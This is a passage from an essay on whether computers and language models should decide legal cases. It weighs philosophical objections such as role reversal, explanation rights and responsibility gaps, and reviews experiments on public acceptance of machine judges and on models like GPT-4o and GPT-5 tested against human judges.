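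In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew a related distinction between reckoning, which is roughly what calculation means here, and judgment. He argued that judgment requires a commitment to getting the world right and taking responsibility for one's actions. A judge in this sense cares whether the file accurately describes the man in front of her, and she stops relying on it if something seems wrong. Smith did not claim that only humans could ever have judgment.

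Someone could program a routine to look for errors in files, and if it caught as many as a conscientious judge, her caring would seem to add nothing to the result. Smith could reply that no list of checks is complete, and that only someone who cares about the man will look for an error that isn't on the list. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about mistakes, and the improved program by definition makes fewer. To object to that program, Smith would have to argue that commitment matters even when it changes no decision, which returns him to the argument about right reasons.

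### Grasping what a sentence is

Weizenbaum's complaint that computers lack human experience can be turned into an argument about punishment. A program can't learn what fear or separation is like from descriptions alone, so it can calculate the number of months in a prison sentence without understanding what serving them is like. Nobody should impose a punishment without understanding it, so the program should not pass sentence.

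The philosopher Frank Jackson's 1982 story of Mary supports the step about descriptions. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. Many people think she learns something when she first sees red. If they are right, someone could know every recorded fact about prison and still have something to learn about it.

But most judges have never been prisoners, so they are like Mary when it comes to prison. They can extrapolate from times when they were lonely and frightened, at boarding school for example, but they may be badly wrong. A program trained on thousands of prisoners' accounts might predict better which sentences ruin people.

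Many lawyers also want judges to keep their feelings out of their decisions. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases* lists "emotional discipline" among the qualities of a good judge, meaning the ability to set aside personal sympathies and antipathies. Huq makes a similar point about welfare offices. He thinks that giving officials more room for empathy without first making them fairer would also give them more room for bias.

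A defender can answer that understanding is different from sympathy. A judge may know how bad prison is and still impose it, without favouring defendants who remind her of her son. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues more broadly that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, and that pointing out how badly humans decide does not show that machines can handle those considerations.

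This reply seems right, but it doesn't show that the person applying a sentence must be the one who understands it. Suppose legislators spent a month in prison before voting on the sentencing tariff, and a program then applied it. People who understood prison would have decided what burglary deserves, probably better than a judge who has never seen a cell. The defender must also claim that someone should understand what *this* man will go through. That claim is most persuasive when his circumstances are unusual, for example if he has a disabled child who depends on him, and least persuasive when the sentence is a fine.

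Making a program more accurate and better at explaining its decisions wouldn't give it any experience, so these improvements don't answer the argument that a judge must know from experience what suffering is. But this requirement concerns feeling, not calculation, so a machine that could suffer would meet it while still calculating. The requirement would also exclude a human judge who had never felt fear or grief.

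### Judges who could be defendants

*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) makes an objection about the judge's position in society. The objection has four steps.

1. In a democracy, people who judge others should be vulnerable to the same process and its effects.
2. This vulnerability makes judgment a form of self-rule, because the judge or juror can think "there but for the grace of god".
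3. A machine cannot stand trial or go to prison.
4. So a machine should not judge, even if it judges better.

Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a burglar today could be tried next year by twelve people like the burglar. They consider this among the best reasons to keep juries, though they don't claim it is why juries came into existence. They also say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

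Real courts often do not satisfy the first premise. An immigration judge who is a citizen cannot be deported, and an adult judge will not be a defendant in a juvenile court. A rich judge could face trial for stealing medicine but almost certainly never will. Unless these courts are all illegitimate, either role reversal is a matter of degree or it is enough for the judge to live under the same legal system as the defendant.

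*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) raises a more basic objection. It argues that role reversal is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. One such end might be to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never have to bear themselves. A program has no comfortable life to protect, so it may not need this restraint, but the people who write and approve the program do, and a legislature could make sure that it applies to them too.

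Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that a citizen judging another citizen is valuable in itself, not only as a safeguard. They added a different defence in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), arguing that role reversal encourages mercy, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle.

Whether they are right about automation depends on what mercy is. If the burglary program takes six months off the sentence of anyone with a sick child, every burglar with a sick child is entitled to that reduction. Mercy in the usual sense goes beyond what any rule requires. A language model might well recommend a lighter sentence after reading a sad letter, even if no rule required it, so a machine could at least produce the same result as mercy. But it may lack compassion, in which case the claim about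 mercy depends on the previous argument about feeling.

Huq doubts that mercy can support a right to a human judge, because mercy is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it. This doesn't quite follow. A job applicant has no right to the job but may have a right to have someone read the application, and a defendant could similarly have a right to be sentenced by someone capable of mercy. Huq's other point is harder to answer. He observes that mercy has become rare even in human criminal courts, which makes it strange to insist on mercy only when the alternative is a machine.

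Role reversal is the clearest example of an argument that a better program would not answer, since it would still apply even if machines became better in every measurable respect. But it too depends on whether the judge could be judged in turn, not on whether the judge calculates, so a machine that society could put on trial and punish would pass the test, while a human king who was immune from prosecution would fail it.

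### Explanations owed to the governed

Huq retells a case from a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into the result. She couldn't have argued against the refusal without knowing what it was based on.

In *The Right to Explanation* (2021), Kate Vredenburgh argues from this kind of case that people have a right to explanations of decisions made about them. In her view, people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and to fit their conduct to the rules. This interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot choose to leave, such as a benefits office. She argues that opaque decisions threaten it, that explanations are necessary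 to protect it, and that institutions can provide them without too great a burden. The explanations would cover both the causes of a decision and the rules meant to justify it. Taylor would need to know which record the check had used and why that sort of record disqualifies anyone.

The philosopher Seth Lazar holds that the public at large must be able to know about and challenge power over people, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible, according to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*. He defines explaining a decision as communicating information that lets some audience reach a justified understanding of it. Taylor might learn everything about her own file from a letter, but voters, who are a different audience, would still not know whether the agency refuses thousands of people on bad records.

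The main objection to both arguments is that human beings are opaque too. Huq notes that scientists have no generally accepted theory of how thought arises in the brain, and that people often can't explain how they reached a conclusion. Courts deal with this by questioning witnesses and requiring records. Engineers have comparable methods for programs, such as changing one fact in a file to see whether the result changes, or choosing a simpler kind of model that people can follow. Huq also points out that officials make many decisions without giving reasons, as when the United States Supreme Court declines to hear a case.

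This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that judges are transparent, but it leaves out the fact that a judge's reasons commit her to a rule that other people can use. If she writes that she took three months off a burglar's sentence because he returned the goods, the next burglar's lawyer can quote her and ask for the same. This is true even if nobody can explain how her brain reached the decision. A language model's explanation creates no such commitment unless somebody makes the model's later decisions follow it.

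Huq replies that programs do contain reasons, which people put there when they chose the data and the goal. Once in the code, these reasons may be harder to manipulate than a judge's. The claim that people put the reasons there is true of a written tariff but only partly true of a fitted formula, since people choose the formula's inputs but not its weights.

In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (2023), the philosopher Elanor Taylor argues that the moral reasons for wanting explanations call for something difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and she recommends evaluating the systems by their outcomes. Outcomes can reveal that a program refuses too many people, but they are less useful to an applicant who wants to know whether to appeal or what to change before she applies again. However, requiring explanations that people can check may reduce accuracy. When nobody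 can list the relevant considerations in advance, the most accurate decision-maker, human or machine, may be one whose reasons are hard to verify.

The improved program does what Vredenburgh's argument requires, and what Lazar's requires too if its makers publish enough about it. A simple tariff meets this requirement better than a judge who relies on a hunch. The requirement is strong, but it applies to human and machine decisions alike.

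Explanations can also be flawed when a person signs them. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time for ruling on disputed unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. A program would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommend a result and supply an analysis. A human referee would sign the decision if they agreed or revise it if they disagreed, in which case the state agency would investigate the discrepancy.

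The claimant would get a document with reasons and a human referee's name on it, but the referee would not have come up with the reasons and might have spent five minutes on them. Disagreeing with the program would take longer and lead to an investigation. This could help find faults in the program, but it gives a busy referee some incentive to agree. Vredenburgh's claimant could use the document to prepare an appeal. Someone who wanted the referee to act for the right reasons, or to understand the claimant's situation, would have much less reason to be satisfied.

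### Harms that nobody can answer for

In 2004 Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for a problem with machines that learn. We usually hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because they can predict and control it. If the machine changes its own rules as it runs, they may not be able to do either. In 2007 Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons.

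1. It is permissible to use deadly force only if someone can fairly answer for wrongful deaths.
2. The programmers can't fairly answer for an act they could not foresee, especially if they gave warning that such things might happen.
3. The commander can't fairly answer for a target that the machine chose.
4. The machine can't answer either, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. So nobody can fairly answer for such deaths, and armies should not use the machines.

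A court that used a learning program would face the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a man who would have come back for trial is kept in jail on the program's recommendation, and he loses his job. The programmers had never heard of him, and the judge followed the recommendation because the program's judgment is usually better than her own.

The third step is the weakest, because the commander knew that nobody could fully predict the machine's choices, and people regularly answer for risks they knowingly take. If tests show that a bail program wrongly detains five people in every hundred, the officials who adopt it have chosen that error rate and can fairly be asked to defend it. Sparrow could reply that they have answered for the policy, but not for what happened to a particular man who was wrongly detained. They may be unable to tell him why he was one of the five.

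That is a real loss, but human courts don't always do better. American judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so the man could not sue a judge who had made the same mistake. If she was careful and guessed wrong, she may not deserve blame either. A court can usually give him an appeal and a record of what the judge thought. An agency that uses a program could provide both, as long as it names someone with the authority to reverse the result.

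The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests closing the responsibility gap by changing the robots. It argues that because military robots will make mistakes, engineers should build them to interpret human blame and respond appropriately. This could make robots safer. But if blame is only a signal that improves later performance, the man who lost his job helps the next defendant by blaming the machine, but nobody is sorry for what happened to him.

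A machine that never made mistakes would leave no gap in responsibility, and the improved program would leave a smaller one. The argument therefore depends on error, though every real program makes some. It doesn't depend on calculation as such, because the burglary tariff is also a calculation and its author can answer for it.

### Whether there is a right to a human decision

European data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". Huq asks whether any moral argument could justify such a right in general. He considers accuracy, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to give reasoned and individual decisions, and harmful effects on others, and concludes that none of them is enough.

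Huq challenges the assumption that facing a person better respects someone's dignity. A welfare applicant may have to describe her failures to a powerful stranger who ranks her quickly and perhaps dislikes her. She might prefer a machine that doesn't judge her character. This seems right for many applications, especially embarrassing ones. It is less convincing when she also wants the stranger's attention, for example to explain something the form has no box for.

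Catherine Taylor's case seems to favour human review, since a person found the mistake. Huq answers that reviewers also make new mistakes, and that some people who appeal, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, will be undeserving. He thinks wealth and education may affect who appeals more than the merits of a case do.

Some invented figures show how even fairly good reviewers could increase the number of errors. A program refuses 1,000 housing applications, 50 of them wrongly, and everyone appeals. The reviewers correct 40 of the 50 mistakes, but they also overturn 10% of the 950 correct refusals, or 95. Errors rise from 50 to 105 because the correct refusals far outnumbered the wrong ones.

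But this counts every error equally. If leaving an eligible family without a home is three times as bad as housing an ineligible one, the harm was 150 before the review (50 × 3) and is 125 after it (10 × 3 + 95). Review is worthwhile in this example whenever a wrongful refusal is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a wrongful grant. Huq is right that wrongful grants also do harm, since the home might have gone to someone needier, and in bail a wrongful release can lead to a serious crime. As he shows, human review can do harm, but whether it does depends partly on a moral judgment about how bad each kind of error is, which the error count leaves out.

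Huq has some evidence that the danger is real. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple written procedure, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges then increased sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities did too. He also cites studies in which probation officers made risk assessments less accurate by overriding them.

He prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which officials would protect by auditing and correcting whole systems. If a database confuses people with similar names, repairing it helps everyone in it, including those who would never have appealed. This is good advice, but Taylor needed a home before the audit was finished. An agency can repair the database and also give her a way to get her own record corrected, without having to let the person who corrects it reconsider the whole decision.

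Defendants may well agree with Huq that results matter most. A man whom the program would release but the judge would jail has little reason to care about the judge's motives. Yet his preference can't settle the matter, because a guilty defendant would choose whichever was more lenient, however bad its reasons. Victims and other citizens also have an interest in how courts decide.

Huq's view has since gained support. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses the shift from human decisions to better ones and predicts that the public's preference for humans may fade. Shany (2023) examines how advocates have won recognition for new human rights through moral claims, analysis of a problem and broad political support. By that standard, a right to a human decision could succeed politically if enough people wanted it, but this wouldn't answer Huq's objections. Adam-Prassl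 (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, considers aims for the right ranging from accurate decisions to individual dignity and concludes that it has achieved none of them. He wants the law to foster human agency by other means rather than rely only on putting a person somewhere in the process.

Huq says in a footnote that he may have no complete response to the view that the law's moral claim on citizens depends on their taking part in it as equals, although he doesn't find it compelling. The role-reversal argument is of this kind. It has little force for a housing check, where Taylor mainly needed someone to correct a record, but more in a criminal trial, where a community condemns one of its members and may owe him judgment by people who could stand in his place. Anyone who accepts this argument has to apply it even to a defendant whom the program would have treated better.

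## Experiments on whether people accept machine decisions

Weizenbaum wrote that no human being *should* be willing to accept a computer's bases for deciding, and no survey can test that. But people who object to machine judges often also predict that the public would never accept them. Researchers usually test this prediction with vignettes, short invented stories in which either a person or a machine makes the same decision. Each participant normally reads one randomly chosen version, so a large difference in average ratings is probably due to whether a person or a machine decided.

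Opinion surveys suggest that the public is divided. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 42% of Americans found automated risk scores acceptable in parole decisions and 56% did not. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), respondents rated on a five-point scale whether the benefits of AI outweighed its risks. The average was about 3.3 for both legal consultation and mediation, slightly above the midpoint, but the same respondents rated AI recommendations slightly below it for fairness, at 2.9. Neither survey covered sentencing by machine.

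### Machines that advise

In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) asked Japanese adults to act as jurors in a murder case. A woman had strangled her husband in his sleep, either because he regularly beat her or because she was fed up with his chronic illness, depending on the version. An experienced judge and an AI trained on case law always gave opposing recommendations, one for prison and the other for a suspended sentence. Participants then chose a point on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

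Ratings averaged 3.43 for the abused wife and 5.20 for the other. It made no detectable difference whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison, although the researchers had expected people to side with the judge when the woman had been a victim of violence. A second experiment, about a man who killed his terminally ill mother, had the same result.

This is good evidence that people didn't strongly prefer the judge's advice, but it doesn't show that they valued the AI's. Every participant saw two conflicting recommendations, so the results would look the same if they had ignored both.

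People may also think less of a judge who takes such advice than of the advice itself. In *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, participants considered judges who relied on their own expertise for bail and sentencing fairer and more legitimate than judges who used AI, even in part. This is compatible with the Japanese result, because a juror may welcome a second opinion and still think that a professional shouldn't need one.

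Surveys about language models suggest similar caution. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) summarizes several. In its summary of a survey of American judges, 9% of respondents thought they should use such models and 68% were uncertain. In another survey, over 70% of court users supported auxiliary uses. These figures are second-hand, so they are only a rough guide.

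### Machines that decide

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) told 1,710 Americans about John Smith, who lost his case in every version of the story. He was denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a marijuana charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller he was robbing had a fatal heart attack. Either a person or an algorithm made the decision, and the story described both as highly competent. In some versions, John had a hearing. If the judge was an algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. Some versions also said that the decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could see how much each factor had mattered.

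Participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.466 points less fair than the human's on a seven-point scale. In a second study, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.578. In that study, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.287 and a decision people could understand raised them by 0.295, and neither effect differed detectably between human and machine judges. Together these gains come to 0.582, about the size of the gap, so an algorithm with a hearing and an understandable decision scored about as well as a human judge with neither.

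Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It supports using machines only where the alternative is a hurried human decision made from documents, like the first decisions about release in Utah. If the human judge also holds a hearing and explains the decision, the gap returns.

The flowchart result is a difficulty for Weizenbaum's view. In the second study, participants rated a human judge about a third of a point fairer when she worked through a flowchart that someone else could replicate than when nobody could describe her reasoning in simple terms. A judge who follows a flowchart is close to calculating. Participants may have liked the clarity rather than the procedure itself, but they evidently didn't mind a judge being this methodical.

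The size of the gap did not detectably depend on the stakes. The type of case affected fairness ratings more than the type of judge did. Based on the published estimates, an algorithm that gave John the maximum sentence for manslaughter scored about 4.4 for fairness, while a human arbitrator who refused him a camera refund scored about 3.6. Participants may have distrusted private arbitration more than they distrusted computers.

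In *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (2022), Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues asked participants to imagine their own divorce. In the larger of two experiments, 1,214 American participants rated their trust in a human judge at 6.58 out of 9 and in an algorithmic judge at 5.65. The difference was larger when they rated how likely they were to take the case to court, at 8.3 out of 11 for the human and 5.36 for the algorithm. They rated the algorithm lower on both measures even though they expected it to be faster and cheaper.

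Trust in the algorithm fell further when the divorce involved emotional difficulties, such as a partner's mental illness, but not when it involved a complicated division of property. This fits the idea that people want a judge who understands suffering, although the extra effect was small and did not extend to their willingness to go to court.

### When the machine's decision turns out well

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports the experiments that come closest to Weizenbaum's claim about correct decisions. Participants in the United States and Canada rated how permissible it was for a person or a computer to make certain decisions, on a five-point scale. For parole decisions, the rating was 3.42 for a committee and 1.80 for a supercomputer called CompNet.

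In a military story, a drone over Baghdad spots a man who looks like a known terrorist in a crowded suburb, and either Colonel Jones or a computer called CompNet decides to fire a missile. The missile either misses the terrorist and kills four children on their way to school, or kills him and slightly injures a few bystanders. Across both endings, participants rated the colonel 3.53 and the computer 1.90, and the gap was not reliably smaller when the strike succeeded. In a story about risky surgery on an injured child who recovered completely, the gap was less than half as large, with the doctor rated 3.43 and the computer 2.71.

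Many people object to a machine's decision even when it has a good result. However, a good result doesn't mean the decision was correct. Firing the missile carried the same risk in both endings, yet participants rated the decision-maker about 0.7 points more acceptable when the result was good. Their ratings therefore partly reflected luck, which is a poor basis for judging who should have made the decision.

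### Is it accuracy or feeling?

Bigman and Gray also asked participants how much each decision-maker could think and feel. Participants gave CompNet 2.73 out of 5 for abilities such as planning, but only 1.20 for those such as fear and compassion. Low ratings on both statistically accounted for much of the aversion to machine decisions in the parole and drone studies. Weizenbaum may therefore have described a common intuition.

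By contrast, Chen and colleagues estimated that beliefs about accuracy explained 29.3% of the fairness gap and beliefs about thoroughness 27.3%. The judge's understanding of John's perspective explained 12.0%, and John's chance to voice his arguments only 2.0%. If they are right, better evidence of accuracy might remove much of the public's objection.

Neither analysis settles the matter, because both infer causes from answers that go together. Participants in the bail study rated fairness before accuracy, so some may have called the algorithm inaccurate because they had just called it unfair. (They had also read that it was very accurate, and apparently some didn't believe it.)

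Direct attempts to make people more willing to accept machine decisions had mixed results. When a medical computer spoke in an expressive voice and claimed to have emotions, listeners were not significantly more willing to let it decide about surgery. They hardly believed the claim, rating the computer 1.95 out of 5 for feeling. However, in an earlier experiment that Watamura and colleagues describe, participants trusted a robot judge as much as a human one when the robot showed empathy toward the defendant.

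A higher success rate increased support for a computer only when participants chose directly between it and a doctor. When both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer succeeded 95% of the time and the doctor 75%, 72% chose the computer. Other participants rated only one of the two and were told the average doctor's success rate for reference. A higher success rate made no significant difference to their ratings.

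In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun and Au Yeong (2025) asked 197 people about ten uses of AI, including an AI lawyer, and found that participants appealed to rules more often when they considered a use unacceptable. Some people may therefore reject machine decisions even when the success rate is high, because they think machines shouldn't make such decisions at all.

### Why the results differ

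The table shows how far the machine's average rating fell below the human's in the studies where the machine made the decision. The gap is given in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual ratings vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 1 puts the machine's average below about 84% of the ratings for the human. The bail figure is calculated from the published standard error.

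| Decision | What participants rated | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death driving | Whether this decision-maker is permissible | 1.6 |
| Parole | Whether this decision-maker is permissible | 1.6 |
| Risky surgery that succeeds | Whether this decision-maker is permissible | 0.6 |
| Divorce | Willingness to go to court | 1.0 |
| Divorce | Trust in the judge | 0.5 |
| Bail | Fairness of the procedure | 0.3 |

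The parole and bail results probably differ partly because the studies asked different questions, even though both decisions concern a person's liberty. A participant can think that an algorithm treated John fairly and still want to forbid such algorithms. The studies also described the decision-makers differently. The parole study described a committee of legal and mental health experts and community representatives, and CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies used for calculations, estimates and decision-making. The bail study described both judges as highly accurate, which makes it a better test of whether people object to a machine simply because it is a machine.

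People are also more willing to accept a computer's involvement when a person makes the final decision. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the surgery, 4 chose the computer, 32 the doctor, and 64 the doctor with advice from the computer. This preference doesn't show that the doctor's involvement improves the decision.

The kind of task also matters. Chen and colleagues cite research, including *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) by Logg, Minson and Moore, that found people sometimes trust computers more than human experts on objective tasks. That seems compatible with distrust of an algorithm in an emotional divorce. But the difference between objective and emotional tasks doesn't explain every result. Watamura and colleagues also cite a study in which 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters.

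Mistakes can reduce trust further. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported that people "erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". In the drone study, though, failure reduced approval of the colonel about as much as approval of the computer. In bail decisions, trust may depend on which mistakes people see. A released defendant who commits a crime may appear in the news, while nobody can identify a jailed defendant who would have come back for trial. The public could therefore turn against a program for releasing too many people even if it more often made the mistake of jailing people it should have released.

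### People with nothing at stake

All these experiments used imaginary cases. Bigman and Gray paid most participants 20 or 30 cents, and acknowledged that the aversion might be weaker or stronger in people affected by the outcome. A defendant who expects a harsh judge might prefer the algorithm, but after months in jail he might badly want a person to listen to him.

Inattentive participants are another problem. In their first experiment, Watamura and colleagues excluded 948 of 1,735 participants for wrongly answering at least one of three simple questions about the story. In the bail-only study, about a fifth of participants couldn't correctly say whether John had received a hearing, so the measured benefit of a hearing is probably smaller than the benefit among people who noticed it.

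Acceptance also depends on who is asked. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Kim and Peng found in a 2024 American study that people generally preferred human judges, but that racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. Yalcin and colleagues suggest that algorithmic judges might be more accepted in countries where people distrust the courts. If so, acceptance of machine judges may partly reflect dissatisfaction with existing human judges.

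### From acceptance to acceptability

The evidence refutes the claim that nobody could accept a machine's decision, but it doesn't show that anyone should accept one. Public opinion gives courts a practical reason for caution. Chen and colleagues point to research showing that people obey the law partly because they consider it fair, and even an accurate court can't help people who avoid it. But opinion can change, so this reason can't support a permanent ban.

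People can also reject machine decisions they have good reason to accept. When rated separately, the computer with a 95% success rate scored 2.63 for permissibility and the doctor with a 75% rate scored 2.94, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A hospital that chose the doctor because of those ratings would have 20 more bad outcomes in every 100 cases. Since most people chose the better computer when they could compare the two, many who objected to it had probably not considered those additional bad outcomes. Others may have objected on principle, and the ratings don't show how many did.

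People can also accept a procedure they should refuse. Participants thought John's treatment was fairer when he could speak to a computer that took his words into account. Their ratings would presumably have risen just as much if the computer had recorded his speech and ignored it, as long as they believed it had used it, but John would have been cheated of his hearing even if he never found out.

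## Language models tested as judges

Moor wanted people to assess a machine judge by the justifications it gave. Nobody could try this when he wrote, because no program could produce a judicial opinion. Language models can now produce one in a minute or two, and lawyers have tested them on real and invented cases.

### Volokh's contest

The law professor Eugene Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposed a contest to determine when a program is good enough to decide cases. He named it after John Henry, the American folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and perhaps ten ordinary judges would write opinions in the same ten cases, and a panel of experts, such as retired judges, would read them without knowing who wrote which. If the program's opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the average judge's did, Volokh would in principle let it decide cases. The program would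 only have to match the people it replaced, so one for the Supreme Court would compete with respected appellate judges, and one for a trial court with trial judges.

The panel would say whether each opinion convinced them that its result was right, rather than whether they admired its craft. Volokh chose persuasion because experts disagree about what is fair or wise, but each can still say whether an opinion persuaded her.

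He put the program's method into a formula. Let M(r) be the most persuasive opinion the program can write for a result r, and let P(o) be how persuasive the panel finds an opinion o. The program chooses the r with the highest P(M(r)) and issues M(r) as its opinion. For the burglar, it might write its best opinions for sentences of twelve, eighteen and twenty-four months. If it estimated that these would convince 40%, 65% and 50% of the panel, it would choose eighteen months.

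If experts tend to overlook a certain kind of bad argument, a program that searches for the most persuasive opinion will favour results that such arguments support. Ordinary judging has this weakness to a lesser degree. Volokh answered that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled advocates. But in court they had an opposing advocate to point out the flaws, and his contest doesn't provide one. Using a second program to generate objections to each opinion before the panel votes would clearly improve the contest.

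To test a program on questions of fact, Volokh proposed showing it recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers already knew the truth, rather than relying on persuasion.

Volokh took the opposite side on Weizenbaum's question. He wrote that people should judge a system only by its output. He would choose a program that generated millions of opinions and screened them over one that followed legal rules, if the first wrote better opinions. He applied the same test to compassion. The panel could mark opinions for compassion, and if the program won, it would be giving compassionate judgments even if it was not itself compassionate.

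That is a good answer to people who value compassion for its effect on defendants, but it won't satisfy Ebrahimi Afrouzi. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), he argues that even a program that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would be undesirable, because it would base its predictions on correlations among things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. Like Weizenbaum, he has to explain why that matters to a defendant who would get the same sentence either way.

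### Good arguments and right results

The closest test to Volokh's contest so far is probably an experiment on teaching. Salinas (2026) reports that evaluators preferred language models' answers to those written by law professors, and flagged 3.53% of the models' answers as harmful, against 12.06% of the professors'. According to Stanford University (2026), the researchers matched the answers for length and structure, and wanted to know whether AI could meet the standard lawyers use to judge each other's arguments. The models apparently met it, but explaining the law to a student is easier than deciding a case, because a good explanation can leave the hard question unanswered.

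Models did much worse in Poland, where researchers gave them the qualifying exam for the body that hears appeals over public contracts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that their factual statements were correct 72% of the time on average, but their legal reasoning less than 40% of the time. The human examiners said one model's written judgment would be "disqualified outright", though later models may well pass the exam.

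*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) raises a more serious difficulty for Moor's suggestion. It had models reason about cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predict the results, and human annotators scored the reasoning. Across 60 answers, the correlation between how comprehensive the reasoning was and whether the prediction matched the court's decision was only 0.08, so someone who trusted the more thorough answers would have gained almost nothing in accuracy. With so few answers, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.3. Comprehensive reasoning also isn't always persuasive, and the court may sometimes have been wrong.

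Using another model to mark the answers doesn't solve this. The same researchers found that their model markers were consistent with one another but not with the human annotators, and the Polish researchers also found that automatic marks differed substantially from human ones. Salinas, however, considered a model reliable enough to extend the teaching evaluation to new systems. Volokh's contest should probably use human judges until someone settles the question.

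### The war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) compared a language model with real judges by repeating an older experiment. In the original, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked American federal judges to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Each judge had 55 minutes and a packet of materials, including briefs that focused on one easily understood point of law.

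The researchers varied whether the precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic in legally irrelevant ways. Each judge saw one of the four resulting versions. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the experiment to law students, and Posner and Saran gave it to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

| Who decided | Did precedent affect the decision? | Did sympathy? |
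|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | No detectable effect | Yes |
| 91 law students | Yes | No clear effect |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No clear effect |

Judges upheld the lower court's decision 45 percentage points more often for one defendant than for the other. That is a very large effect, but with about 16 judges for each defendant, it amounts to a difference of about seven judges. With so few judges, a moderate effect of precedent could also have gone undetected. Spamann and Klöhn deliberately used a weak precedent, which a judge might properly give little weight, but law professors they surveyed still expected it to matter more than the defendant's character.

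Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another prompt they told it to take sympathy into account. Its answers sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always set them aside as legally irrelevant. The experiment shows only that several prompts failed to change this tendency, and training the model on different examples might still change it. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Posner and Saran had the model Claude write and then lightly edited, therefore overstates the result when it calls the tendency "deeply embedded" in GPT-4o's architecture.

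### The car crash

Posner and Saran's follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*, tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5, on a problem much like D'Amato's main example. The problem came from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024), which asked 61 federal judges whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a fictitious car accident. The people involved lived in one of these states and crashed in the other.

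Each judge had to imagine sitting in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened, while South Dakota courts follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The researchers also varied which state the accident happened in and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

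GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

Guessing would have scored about 50%, because there were only two possible answers. Judges would also have scored about 50% if they had all applied the law of the place of the accident, since all those in Wyoming would have been right and all those in South Dakota wrong. Spamann and Klerman report in their summary, *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to follow the place-of-accident rule. The low score may partly reflect this habit rather than guessing.

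It also depends on what counts as an error. Posner and Saran defined an error as a departure from the law, but acknowledged that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it allows. A judge in the South Dakota versions who weighed the states' connections differently hasn't obviously made a mistake. But judges also made errors in the Wyoming versions, where this defence isn't available.

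There are other reasons not to read the scores as a general ranking. Federal judges normally have clerks to research a question like this, and in the experiment they had 50 minutes. Running one model many times shows how consistent that model is, not how a large group of different models would perform. The original experiments were public before Posner and Saran repeated them, so the models may have been trained on descriptions of them. Even so, D'Amato wanted to give computers this sort of procedural question, and the result supports him.

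### Error or mercy

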